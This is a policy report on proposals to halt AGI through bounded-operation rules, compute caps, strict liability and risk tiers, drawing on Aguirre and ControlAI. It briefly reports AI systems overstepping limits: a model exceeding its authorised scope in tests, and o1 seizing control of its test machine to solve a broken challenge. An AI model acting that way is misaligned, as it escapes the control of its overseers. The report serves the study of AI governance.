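# Tool-only AI proposals that use bounded-operation rules to halt AGI

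## What a bounded-operation rule is and how it can stop general AI

A bounded-operation rule is a legal requirement that a developer state and demonstrate limits on what an AI system can do and what it can use before building or releasing it. Several advocacy groups proposed such rules between 2023 and 2026. One version is in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies. Another is in *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), which ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligent AI, sent to the White House office gathering comments for a national AI plan. Both Aguirre and ControlAI believe that companies are a few years away from AI that nobody will be able to control. They want governments to prevent this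 and to leave useful, limited AI on the market.

The limits include task bounds, which restrict the kinds of work a system can do, and resource bounds, which restrict what it can use, such as computation, running time, money, network access or copies of itself. Most ordinary software, such as a payroll program, meets both without deliberate effort. The best-known AI products of the 2020s have no obvious task bound, so a rule that sounds like routine product safety could stop a whole line of technology.

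### Kinds of AI

Developers build and train narrow AI for a small, fixed set of tasks. No human can foresee a strong chess program's moves, for example, but it will only play chess. General-purpose AI does many kinds of task, including ones nobody specifically trained it for. OpenAI trained GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, to generate text accurately, and the model turned out to have many abilities its developers had neither predicted nor intended. For Aguirre, the main difference is that narrow AI can surprise people with its results, while general-purpose AI can also surprise them with the range of things it does. Aguirre accepts that engineers could in principle build AI with guaranteed limits on its behaviour, but thinks current methods do not produce it.

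In this report, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that is highly autonomous, general and capable, at or above the level of human experts. Other definitions exist, and the choice between them matters when writing a law. ControlAI defines AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can do, without requiring autonomy. Leaked documents reportedly showed that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to define it as AI that can generate at least $100 billion in profits. Superintelligence is a stage beyond AGI, in which AI far exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks.

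The proposals would still allow tool AI, which is AI that stays under human control because it lacks at least one of high autonomy, high generality and high capability, or because it has guaranteed limits. Tool AI includes narrow systems such as self-driving cars, which act by themselves but only drive. It also includes a system that can answer hard questions on any subject but cannot act on its answers, because that system is general and capable but not autonomous.

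The idea is older than the current proposals. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that a tool works out the best action and reports it, while an agent also carries it out. *Tools versus agents* reproduces his wording, and *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* gives his example, Google Maps. Drexler (2019) moved the emphasis from who acts to how limited the job is. *Reframing Superintelligence* described advanced AI as a collection of services, such as translation, that deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times".

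### The four steps

The proposals share four basic steps, though none presents them in quite this way. The law forbids the system by default. The developer declares the system's tasks and resources, then shows in advance that the system will stay within them. A regulator then accepts or rejects that demonstration.

A bounded-operation rule affects AlphaFold and a general agent very differently. AlphaFold, made by Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of building blocks. A general agent is software that acts for its user across many kinds of task and can browse the web, write code and spend money. OpenAI's Dots, personal assistants launched in September 2026, are a current example. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* mentions scheduling meetings, arranging travel and debugging computer systems among their jobs. They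 can also sign in to websites, according to Ortiz's *Dots opens up* (2026), and a ChatGPT feature called Wallet completes purchases once the user approves them.

A bounded-operation rule would require AI developers to get permission first, as makers of medicines must. In most industries, a company may build what it likes unless the state finds a reason to stop it. In its purest form, the rule would cover both AlphaFold and a general agent. ControlAI softens it by requiring a training licence only for models that use more than 10²⁵ FLOP (arithmetic operations). GPT-4 took roughly twice that amount, by the estimate that Aguirre cites. AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth as much as GPT-4, or one fifty-thousandth of the threshold, so its developer would not need a training licence, though ControlAI's bans on particular dangerous capabilities would still apply. Developers of a general agent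 could not expect to stay below the threshold, because leading general models were already using between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP by early 2025.

ControlAI would require anyone who builds an application on a licensed model to declare its intended purposes and sectors. This is meant to close a loophole in which a company builds a dangerous general-purpose model and seeks approval for one harmless-looking use. A developer could declare AlphaFold's purpose in a sentence and its resource limits in little more: a set amount of computation per protein, no money, and no need for the open internet. A declaration for the agent is difficult to write. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives everyday examples that include noticing a rise in an internet bill, starting a refund request, watching for apartments, rearranging volunteers' shifts, and helping to build a website and then looking for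 customers. A complete list of permitted tasks would exclude most of what makes the product useful, while a phrase broad enough to cover everything, such as "assists the user with daily life and work", would not limit what the agent could do.

In the demonstration, the developer presents a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. For a system that acts autonomously, Aguirre says a guarantee should consist of the probability that something happens and a reason to believe that number. AlphaFold's developer can argue largely from the system's design. AlphaFold takes in a protein sequence and outputs a set of coordinates, so it can predict the wrong shape but can't take an unexpected action, such as making a purchase. Some narrow systems can still be dangerous, and Aguirre would put an expert virology system under stricter scrutiny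 even if it were narrow and passive.

A developer can perhaps demonstrate an agent's resource bounds but not its task bound. Resource bounds are comparatively easy to demonstrate because people can count computation and cap spending, for instance by requiring the user's approval for purchases. Testers can report that the agent did nothing outside its declared tasks during the tests, but this doesn't show that it will stay within them later, when it gets a request nobody anticipated. Permission to write code makes the task bound even harder to demonstrate, since the agent can then produce new programs whose behaviour also needs bounding.

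*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) described two main arguments a developer can make. One is that the system is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, which tests for dangerous capabilities can support. For a more capable system, the developer has to argue that safeguards work or that the system will not use its capabilities to cause a catastrophe. The paper added that nobody yet knew how to reliably assure the safety of systems with significantly more dangerous capabilities. The rule's practical effect would depend largely on how far that is still true.

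The regulator can now approve AlphaFold quickly or even automatically. ControlAI provides for automatic approval of applications that closely resemble ones already licensed and add no significant capability. Under the default set at the start of the procedure, the regulator can refuse the agent if the developer has failed to show the agent's limits, without having to find that it is dangerous. Any doubt counts against the developer. If a developer broke the prohibitions, ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would let the regulator withdraw its licences, delete its systems and even pursue it criminally.

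### Three routes to a halt

The agent in this example fails the rule even though no clause mentions AGI. This is one of three ways a law can stop AGI. The proposals mix them freely, and an objection to one often does not apply to the others.

A law can ban AGI or superintelligence by name. ControlAI takes this approach to superintelligence, with a flat rule that AI must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks. Legislators took up the approach in 2026. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports on bills in the United States and Britain that would ban superintelligent AI, and ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) describes one by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would also pause the development of advanced AI systems. An advantage of such a law is that voters can see what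 it prohibits, but someone has to decide whether a given system meets the definition. Aguirre concedes that no existing definition of AGI will get everyone to agree on whether or when it exists, and a developer with billions at stake has a strong incentive to argue that its system falls just short. A ban on superintelligence alone also leaves AGI legal, unless another part of the law covers it.

A law can instead put the burden of proof on developers. It names no forbidden technology but requires every developer to demonstrate bounds, as in the four steps. If no AGI developer can do that, the law is a de facto ban on AGI. ControlAI's prohibition of "unbounded" AI, meaning systems without an adequate safety case, works this way. Aguirre proposes a softer version that leaves AGI legal but makes its developers strictly liable, meaning responsible for harm whether or not they were at fault. A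 safe harbour exempts developers from this stricter liability if they show that their system is weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable.

Under this approach, legislators don't have to settle what AGI is, but the law's effect depends on how much evidence the regulator demands and whether the science exists to provide it. A lenient regulator might approve nearly everything, and a strict one might refuse systems far short of AGI. If researchers one day learn to prove the limits of a general system, the ban would end without a vote to repeal it. Some supporters would see that as an advantage. The campaign site for *Keep the Future Human* says that systems combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy must not be built until people can guarantee that they are secure, which both defines the banned systems and sets a burden of proof.

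The remaining route is a legal cap on the amount of computation used to train or run a model. In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) proposed a global cap on training computation and a requirement that developers show in advance that risks stay below acceptable levels. Aguirre suggests 10²⁷ FLOP as the starting limit for training, more than any system had used by March 2025, and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running a model, to keep AI from becoming too powerful or too fast. A cap requires no theory of intelligence, since inspectors can count computation, and the specialised chips come from a handful of companies.

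A cap on computation limits risk only loosely because, as Aguirre points out, computation is a proxy for capability and capability is a proxy for risk. Aguirre does not expect a cap by itself to prevent a dangerous AGI unless the limit is quite low. A fixed cap also becomes less effective as methods improve. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most capable systems followed the same curve, after five years developers could build a system under the cap that would have needed almost a hundred times as much computation at the start. To remain effective, the cap has to keep coming down, and each reduction means another political fight. This is partly why Aguirre uses the cap mainly against superintelligence and relies on liability and safety cases, arranged in tiers of risk, for AGI.

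### General AI in December 2026

When Miotti and Wasil wrote in October 2023, halting AGI meant not building something new. In March 2025 Aguirre could still describe general AI as mostly tool-like, an assistant that generally took no actions of its own, but that description is now out of date. On 2 December 2026 OpenAI made Dots available worldwide on its Plus plan, extended them to the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland, and turned them on by default for its enterprise customers. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that they proactively complete tasks on a user's computer and compete with Meta's assistant, Muse. Whether such agents amount to AGI is debatable, but a burden-of-proof rule would apply either way, because it requires the developer to demonstrate their bounds. A government that adopted such a rule now, and applied it to release as well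 as training, would have to either withdraw products that people use every day or exempt what is already on sale and halt only what comes next. Aguirre warned in 2025 that once a system is in use, and others of the same capability have spread, rolling it back is exceedingly hard.

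## Anthony Aguirre's plan to close the gates to AGI

Anthony Aguirre published the first version of his essay in November 2023, revised it in February and September 2024, and expanded it into *Keep the Future Human* in March 2025. The "gates" are the thresholds to AGI and superintelligence, which Aguirre wants humanity not to cross. He writes in a personal capacity, so the plan is not official Future of Life Institute policy.

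### The argument for stopping

Companies compete to build more capable general-purpose AI, and each generation helps them build the next by writing code, designing chips and improving training methods. Aguirre sees nothing in this loop that would slow it down. He therefore expects AI to reach the level of human experts and soon pass it, if only because a developer could run many expert-level copies in parallel and at high speed. He also expects people to lose control of such AI, even if engineers solve some of the technical problems.

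The main technical problem is that nobody knows how to make a powerful system reliably care about what people want. Training can teach it what people value and what they like to hear, but Aguirre compares the result to a psychopath who knows the rules and follows them only when it suits him. Even if engineers solved this and built a system that always did good, it would have to refuse harmful orders, so its owners would not fully control it. If they instead built one that obeyed every order, rival governments would see its owner as a threat to their existence and try to steal or destroy the system. Aguirre thinks the struggle would end in ruin for everyone, in one group's victory over the rest, or in a standoff where hostile powers hand more and more decisions to their AI to keep up.

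Some of these arguments are stronger than others. A system that refuses to help with a murder but lets its operators switch it off is still under control in an important sense, so the conflict between obedience and goodness doesn't show that control must fail. The prediction of attack is also uncertain, since no rival attacked the United States to end its nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949. The case depends mostly on the claim that nobody can yet make powerful AI reliably safe. A developer could in principle refute that claim with a demonstration, and the later versions of the plan allow developers to attempt one.

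### From one limit to four measures

In 2023 Aguirre wanted to close a single gate, to what he then called superhuman general-purpose AI, by limiting computation to near the level of the best systems of the day. He meant the limit as a precaution and did not claim to know that this level was the dangerous one. He argued that nobody knows how far AI can advance before people can no longer stop it, and that stopping gets harder as the systems become more powerful.

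The September 2024 version gave example limits of 10²⁶ FLOP for training, about five times what GPT-4 took, and 10¹⁶ FLOP per second for running a model, about thirty times the speed of the best consumer graphics card. In a footnote, Aguirre described a different rule, under which developers would get a licence only after showing that a system's risks and benefits met a quantitative threshold, which he said superhuman systems might never meet. But he expected such a rule to be hard to define and enforce, and he treated the limit on computation as the foundation.

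In March 2025 the idea in the footnote became a large part of the plan. *How to not build AGI*, the chapter of Keep the Future Human that contains the legislative proposals, combines compute accounting, compute caps, strict liability, and tiered safety standards. Aguirre also replaced "superhuman general-purpose AI" with a definition of AGI built from three properties. He raised the training cap tenfold, to 10²⁷ FLOP, and the running cap ten-thousandfold, to 10²⁰ FLOP per second. The higher caps suit a narrower purpose, since they mainly have to hold back superintelligence, whereas the 2024 limit had to hold back superhuman AI in general.

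### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre reads the letters of AGI as autonomy, generality and intelligence, and considers the danger most acute where all three are high, which he calls the triple intersection. A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. It has strong generality if it is general-purpose and can also learn new tasks to a significant degree. It has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best, and a general system must do so across a broad range of tasks.

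Aguirre looks at the combination because a system with all three properties can directly replace people, and even whole groups of people. If one property is missing, people keep a role. For example, an expert can catch the mistakes of a mediocre personal assistant. Aguirre doesn't regard systems that lack one of the properties as harmless. He compares them to a chainsaw, and systems with all three to a pet tiger.

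The boundary around autonomy is the least stable of the three. A developer can turn a question-answering model into an agent by adding software that feeds its answers back to it as instructions and connects it to a browser. Aguirre anticipates this by considering what a system could easily be made to do. As general models improve, simpler additions will be enough to make them competent agents, so it will be harder to call them passive, and the permitted category of general, expert but passive AI may shrink.

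### Counting and capping computation

Aguirre starts with computation because advanced chips are easier to control than software, which crosses borders easily and costs almost nothing to copy. One firm, ASML, makes the machines needed to etch these chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority of them. A standards body, such as the American agency NIST, would write a method for counting computation. Developers would then report the totals for every model above 10²⁵ FLOP in training or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second in operation. Good-faith quarterly estimates would be enough at first, but eventually each output would carry a cryptographically attested total.

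Aguirre's method traces the causes of an output and counts every computation that could have changed the output by having a different result. This includes the computation used to run the model, train it and prepare its data, as well as the computation of any other AI model that produced some of that data. The tracing stops where a person has significantly changed the input, and the count excludes trial models that people examined and discarded.

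For example, if a company spends 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP on a large model and then another 2 × 10²⁶ training a small model on the large one's answers, the small model's total is 1.1 × 10²⁷. That is over the cap, although neither training run was. Without this provision, a company could stay under the cap by splitting its work into stages. The cut-off for human changes could still cause long disputes, since a training set can mix text by people, text by models, and model text that people have edited.

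A system's running speed is the computation used to produce its next output divided by the time since its last one. Aguirre wants to limit it because people can't stay meaningfully involved in a system that works dramatically faster than they do. By his rough conversion, the cap of 10²⁰ FLOP per second equals about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI's whole fleet was equivalent to 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, so a single system at the cap could use about a seventeenth of it. The cap is generous for one agent, but it would be tight for a popular model if a regulator counted all its simultaneous conversations together. A regulator might do so, because Aguirre suggests using the total speed of the cluster that runs the model as a shortcut.

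Enforcement would rely on security features in the chips. Many phones already block unapproved software, and their makers can lock stolen ones remotely. With similar features in AI chips, a "governor", by default the company that sold the chips, could license a set amount of computation at a time and stop a model by withholding the next licence. It could limit the size of a cluster by restricting which chips connect to each other. It could also check a chip's location by timing its reply to a signed message. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the sender.

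Under the plan, the US executive branch would first ask companies to stop new training runs above the cap. Within about a year, the government would require developers to register runs above 10²⁵ FLOP and require remote permission for computation on clusters capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips would then negotiate an agreement and create an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency could lower the caps as methods improved, or raise them if developers could guarantee safety. Aguirre thinks this depends on the United States and China each deciding for its own reasons not to build superintelligence, because nobody has a good record of stopping major powers from developing a technology they strongly want.

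### Liability and its safe harbours

International agreements and new regulators take time, and even the European Union's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to entry into force. Aguirre therefore proposes that legislators first clarify who pays when AGI causes harm. Companies that build or host a system at the triple intersection would face the strict, no-fault liability that American law already applies to explosives and wild animals. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could pursue any company responsible for the system, and the companies would divide the cost among themselves. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases.

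Ordinary liability depends on fault, which Aguirre expects to be very hard to establish when many companies contribute to a system and none understands how it works. He also expects lawsuits to take years and end in fines too small to matter to the largest companies.

A developer could return to ordinary liability through any of several safe harbours. One covers models that use at most a tenth of the capped amounts, or 10²⁶ FLOP in training and 10¹⁹ FLOP per second in operation. To claim it, a developer only has to supply credible estimates. The others cover systems of these kinds:

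- weak systems, which perform below expert level at their intended tasks;
- narrow systems, which have a fixed and quite limited set of tasks that they were designed and trained for;
- passive systems, which can do very little without direct human involvement, even after modest modification;
- systems with a guarantee that they are safe, secure and controllable.

A developer claiming one of these would prepare a safety case for a government agency or an accredited auditor to approve. A company that built AGI without one would bear the full cost of any harm. Aguirre hopes companies will respond by waiting to build AGI until they can make it trustworthy.

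A company can't pay out more than it is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit deters a catastrophe no more than it deters a harm just large enough to bankrupt the company. The threat also does little to deter an executive who is convinced that the system is safe. Aguirre accepts that liability is the wrong mechanism for preventing large-scale risks to the public. He adds that courts should be able to order a halt to clearly dangerous work, and he wants regulation to take over once it is ready.

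### The five tiers

The regulation sorts systems into five risk tiers, from RT-0 to RT-4, mainly by counting how many of the three properties are strong.

| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | No duties | No duties |
| RT-1 | Strong in one of them | No duties | Possibly a safety case for national authorities to approve, depending on risk and use |
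| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with the national authority | An approved safety case that puts the risk of major harm below a set level, plus independent safety audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | The national authority's approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees the limit on risk, plus cybersecurity, controllability, a permanent kill switch, alignment with human values and robustness to malicious use |
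| RT-4 | Above 10²⁷ FLOP in training or 10²⁰ FLOP per second in operation | Forbidden until an international agreement lifts the cap | Forbidden until an international agreement lifts the cap |

Under RT-3, a developer that trained an AGI with 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP could sell it in any country whose authorities accepted its safety case. If the developer used 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, no safety case would be enough, because national regulators can't lift the compute cap. Aguirre separates the cap from the safety-case requirement because he thinks prohibitions need precise definitions and international agreement. If only one country banned superintelligence, developers could move to another. He would also endorse a stricter plan that put all frontier development under a single international body, but he thinks it would take even more political will.

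The duties before training are hard to assign in practice. A developer can calculate in advance how much computation a run will use, but may not find out whether a model matches experts across many fields until training is over. If the developer predicts two strong properties and the model turns out to have three, the developer will have built an AGI after only registering the run. A careful regulator would have to treat every large general-purpose run as a possible RT-3 system, which would bring many more projects under the stricter duties.

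### A number and a reason to believe it

RT-3 requires a guarantee, which Aguirre defines strictly as a probability with a reason to believe it. In *Engineering the future*, part of Keep the Future Human, he takes this standard from other safety-critical fields, where engineers calculate figures such as the mean time between failures and defend them in published safety cases. A developer therefore can't meet the requirement by reporting that it found no problems, or by putting the risk at one in a million without showing how it derived that figure.

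Tests can supply both, but only for fairly large risks. If a system fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance that it passes *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. A thousand trials without a failure therefore show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. To show that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million trials without a failure, on tasks that resemble real use.

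The announcement of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives an example of a test result that falls short of a guarantee. OpenAI released the model in September 2026 and tested whether it would exceed its permitted scope when a task was difficult or impossible. GPT-6 Astra did so in 0% of cases, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases when it ran without production safeguards. This is a large improvement, but a score of 0% rules out only failure rates high enough to show up in the number of trials run.

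Aguirre looks to mathematical proof for stronger assurance. Engineers would write a program to have a certain property, such as allowing a person to shut it down, and formally prove that it does. They can already do this for short programs and simple properties. Aguirre hopes that AI tools for finding proofs will extend the method to the software wrapped around a model, and perhaps to the model itself. However, a proof covers only the properties that engineers specify. They can state "a person can shut it down" precisely as a property of software, but RT-3 also requires "alignment with human values", which nobody has an agreed way to state as a theorem.

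### Four systems in the tiers

AlphaFold belongs in RT-1 by Aguirre's criteria. Its expert-level predictions make it strong in intelligence, but it is narrow and passive. Its developer would have no duties before training but might have to prepare a safety case before release.

GPT-4 also falls in RT-1, but for a different reason. Aguirre lists it as strong in generality but not in autonomy or intelligence, so it shares a tier with AlphaFold despite using vastly more computation. His judgment on autonomy is debatable, since in 2023 programmers built AutoGPT, a program that let GPT-4 choose its own next steps. If a regulator decided that AutoGPT showed GPT-4 could easily be made autonomous, GPT-4 would move up to RT-2.

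Aguirre lists OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, among systems with strong intelligence. It is also at least as general as GPT-4, so it belongs in RT-2 or higher. Its exact tier depends on its autonomy, which Aguirre does not assess. It would stay in RT-2 if it only answered questions, but its developer would struggle to show that nobody could easily turn it into an agent.

GPT-6 Astra is strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. OpenAI describes it autonomously filling out online forms, updating customer records, and installing and testing software. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an early-access review in a newsletter for AI engineers, found that it could deploy and debug entire systems, direct other agents, and stay coherent over billions of tokens, the small chunks of text that a model processes. The range of this work shows its generality. Its intelligence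 shows in its 98% score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, and in the long-standing open problems it has helped to solve. Its lower score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, would probably not put it in a lower tier, because the criterion is expert performance across a broad range of tasks, not success at everything. GPT-6 Astra therefore belongs in RT-3 at least.

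### Whether the newest models exceed the cap

GPT-6 Astra would be in RT-4, and therefore forbidden, if OpenAI used more than 10²⁷ FLOP to train it. Outsiders usually have to estimate such figures. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* explains that the institute sometimes had to infer a model's training computation from its test scores because the developer had disclosed too little. This is a good argument for Aguirre's accounting measure, because without it a regulator could not tell which models the cap covers.

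When Aguirre chose 10²⁷ FLOP, it was well above the compute used to train frontier models. The first model estimated to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Growth then appeared to stall. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculated that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the trend of earlier GPT models, but OpenAI trained it with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won’t*, Epoch AI attributed this to market pressure and to new methods that OpenAI had not yet learned to scale up, and expected the next flagship model to use more. In July 2026 the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, half the cap.

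More recent evidence suggests that the frontier has passed Aguirre's cap. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Nesov (2026) estimates from the available hardware that a leading 2026 model, which he thinks is probably Anthropic's Mythos 5, used 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. This is an estimate rather than a disclosed figure, and if the true number is a quarter lower, the model is under the cap. However, the estimate covers only pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. Aguirre's total would be higher because he also counts all later training and the computation used to produce any training data that came from other models.

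In PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says GPT-6 Astra was the company's first training run on more than 100,000 chips. Each was an Nvidia Blackwell chip, which can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. By a rough calculation, if training used 40% of that capacity, the cluster ran at 10²⁰ FLOP per second and would have reached the cap of 10²⁷ FLOP in 10⁷ seconds, or just under four months. With 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast, it would have taken about two months. A run of ordinary length could therefore have ended above or below the cap, and Aguirre's wider count makes it more likely that the model is above it.

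Together, the estimates make it likely that at least one model of 2026 exceeds the cap, though probably not by much. It is unclear whether o3 qualifies for the computation safe harbour, which has a lower threshold. Nesov's figures imply that o3's base model was trained with about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is too much to qualify, but Epoch AI's finding that Grok-3 was the first model above 10²⁶ implies that it was trained with less than that.

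### From a halt to a rollback

If a government adopted Aguirre's 2025 limits unchanged in December 2026, it would have to roll back existing systems as well as halt new ones. The cap applies to the total computation behind any model output, so every answer from a model above the cap would break the law, even if the developer never trained another model. The tiers would also restrict existing systems, and applying them requires no estimate of computation. GPT-6 Astra, for example, is already on sale, and as an RT-3 system it would need an approved safety case with a guarantee that meets Aguirre's definition.

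Legislators could begin more gently by raising the training cap to 10²⁸ FLOP, which would leave every current model on the market. Aguirre's plan allows this because its initial pause covers only new training runs and he always meant the caps to be adjustable. But they would be repeating a pattern of raising the limit after models pass it. Grok-3 passed the limit of 10²⁶ about five months after Aguirre used it as his example in September 2024, and the limit of 10²⁷ probably lasted less than two years. The models between the old and new limits have not caused the loss of control that he fears, which suggests that the first limit was stricter than necessary. This doesn't show that the next limit would be safe, and Aguirre says that the right number depends on a better understanding of how capability grows with computation.

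A cap of 10²⁸ FLOP might not last long either. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that the largest data centre of December 2025 could complete more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4's each month. The cap of 10²⁷ FLOP equals about 50 such runs, so that site would have needed up to two and a half months to reach it. Lee expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to manage more than 225 a month by the end of 2027, enough to reach 10²⁷ FLOP in a week and 10²⁸ in a little over two months.

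## ControlAI's ban on unbounded AI

ControlAI's ban on unbounded AI covers any system whose dangerous capabilities nobody can reliably limit or predict in advance, however little computation went into it. ControlAI uses computation to decide which developers need a licence, but the ban has no numerical threshold. A cap on computation goes out of date as hardware and training methods improve. The idea behind the ban began as an engineering programme at Conjecture, an AI safety company whose chief executive, Connor Leahy, wanted to build AI with known limits.

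### Cognitive emulation

Conjecture announced the programme in February 2023 in a forum post, *Cognitive Emulation*. The goal was to build "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs". A boundable system would be safe because its makers knew in advance roughly what it could and could not do, whereas an aligned AGI would be safe because it pursued the right aims. Conjecture thought boundable systems would be far simpler to build.

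Engineers would copy the steps of human reasoning, but not the neurons of the brain. A chess program built this way would play well for the same reasons that a human player does. Conjecture wanted to minimise what it called "Magic", computation that works although nobody knows how, and to keep track of where any remained in the system. On a web page with the same title, Conjecture contrasts this with the usual approach, in which developers train one model to be as general and powerful as possible, build agents on top of it and give them open access to tools. Conjecture would train language models for specific, predictable tasks and use them sparingly, as components of a larger system.

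The system would also stay within the human range of ability. Conjecture argued that ordinary laws and institutions tacitly depend on human limits and would fail for AGI because nobody can make it keep to those limits. A company should be able to replace its staff with cognitive emulations without drastically changing how the company behaves. How to stop at the human level is a hard question, which Leahy discussed in a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023). Human limits also include speed and number. A program that reasons exactly like an accountant, but a thousand times faster and in a million copies, is well outside the limits that existing law relies on. A bound on ability therefore also requires a bound on resources.

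Outsiders could not judge whether the programme would work, because Conjecture withheld most technical details for fear of helping companies racing to build AGI. One reader of the post doubted that researchers could explain enough of a language model's inner workings. The one result this reader had studied closely gave a clear match only for single-layer linear models. Another reader asked how the method would win users if it could not compete with ordinary deep learning, and whether lawmakers would have to ban every system that lacked its benefits. Conjecture had already conceded that its path to AGI was slower, and compared it to Deep Blue, the chess computer that needed a lot of specialised human work and was still far weaker than the later AlphaZero.

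By October 2023, Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder and director, was working for both Conjecture and ControlAI. A paper by Miotti and Wasil proposed a global compute cap and a multinational consortium to put AGI under democratic oversight. A year later, ControlAI proposed a law that would allow AI to be built only if its bounds are known.

### *A Narrow Path*

ControlAI's *A Narrow Path*, published in October 2024, is a plan to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for at least 20 years. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti called the figure a forcing function because planners have to check whether all the measures together would hold for that long, which is a harder test than whether each one helps a little. He thought superintelligence could arrive within 3 to 15 years. He also thought governments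 that moved very quickly could build the necessary institutions and scientific foundations in less than 20 years, but he wanted to allow for delays because such work is hard and plans tend to overrun.

Under the plan, countries would first pass laws and create regulators to stop the development of uncontrollable AI. They would then set up an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to keep rivalry between states from undoing the restrictions. With both in place, researchers would work on a science of intelligence that could support powerful AI under human control. Miotti compares the current state of this science to the study of heat before anyone could measure temperature. Developers know that more computing power produces a more capable model, but they can't calculate how much a model needs to match a human programmer or become good at persuasion.

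The national laws would ban superintelligence directly, along with AI that improves other AI, AI that can break out of its environment, and unbounded AI. Miotti wants to ban self-improvement and breakout because either ability would defeat every other limit. He gave a small example from OpenAI's 2024 tests of its o1 model, in which a fault in the testers' setup made a hacking challenge impossible. The model gained control of the machine running the challenge, started a new environment there and solved it. It never left the server, and people dispute whether this counts as breaking out, which is partly why Miotti wants outside inspectors to decide such cases.

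A regulator could revoke licences, prosecute individuals, stop a training run and, in an extreme case, dissolve a company and auction its assets.

### What makes a system unbounded

Miotti wants AI developers to work out what a model can do before they build it, as engineers calculate how many cars a bridge will carry. At present, developers may still be discovering what a model can do a year after testing and releasing it. He thinks some developers could meet this standard easily. For example, a program that looks for cancer in medical scans is trained only on such images, can output only text and cannot run code, so its developer can say with confidence that it won't hack other computers.

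The interviewer suggested that "unbounded" was another word for "general". Miotti disagreed. He believes that engineers could in principle bound a general system, short of a full superintelligence, but that nobody has done it yet. He added that the bounds need to cover only dangerous or illegal capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or revealing nuclear secrets. This is much less demanding than listing everything a system can do, because a developer would only have to show that the system lacks the few dangerous capabilities.

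Miotti's example of sufficient proof is a guarantee that a model has had no chemistry in its training data and has not worked the subject out from other text. A developer that trains on much of the internet would struggle to remove every trace of chemistry. After release, it would also have to keep the model from reading web pages about chemistry or textbooks that users paste in. The resulting chatbot would be safe in this respect but of little use to a student or a nurse.

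ControlAI has worded the ban in at least two ways. In its letter to the White House science office, it would forbid anyone to develop or deploy an AI system "unless a robust safety case can be made regarding their capabilities of concern". In its brief for governments in general, it describes a safety case as "robust arguments for why the AI won't use the capabilities of concern". A developer could satisfy the brief's definition with a model that can explain how to make nerve gas but reliably refuses to. Miotti's comparison with bridges suggests a stricter standard, under which the developer knows beforehand what the model will be able to do.

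The choice of wording matters a great deal for general AI. Developers can test a finished model's refusals and report the results, but they have much less evidence about what an untrained model will be able to do. Both versions of the ban cover development as well as deployment, so a strict regulator could demand the safety case before a model exists to test.

### The letter to the White House

ControlAI sent its letter on 14 March 2025, after the government asked for ideas on how to sustain American dominance in AI. It argued that narrow tools could deliver cancer research, economic growth and national security without the danger of AGI. It thought AGI might be only two to four years away and compared it to the Doomsday Machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*. It wanted Congress to turn the US AI Safety Institute into an independent regulator, with commissioners from both parties and funding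 from fees on the companies it regulated.

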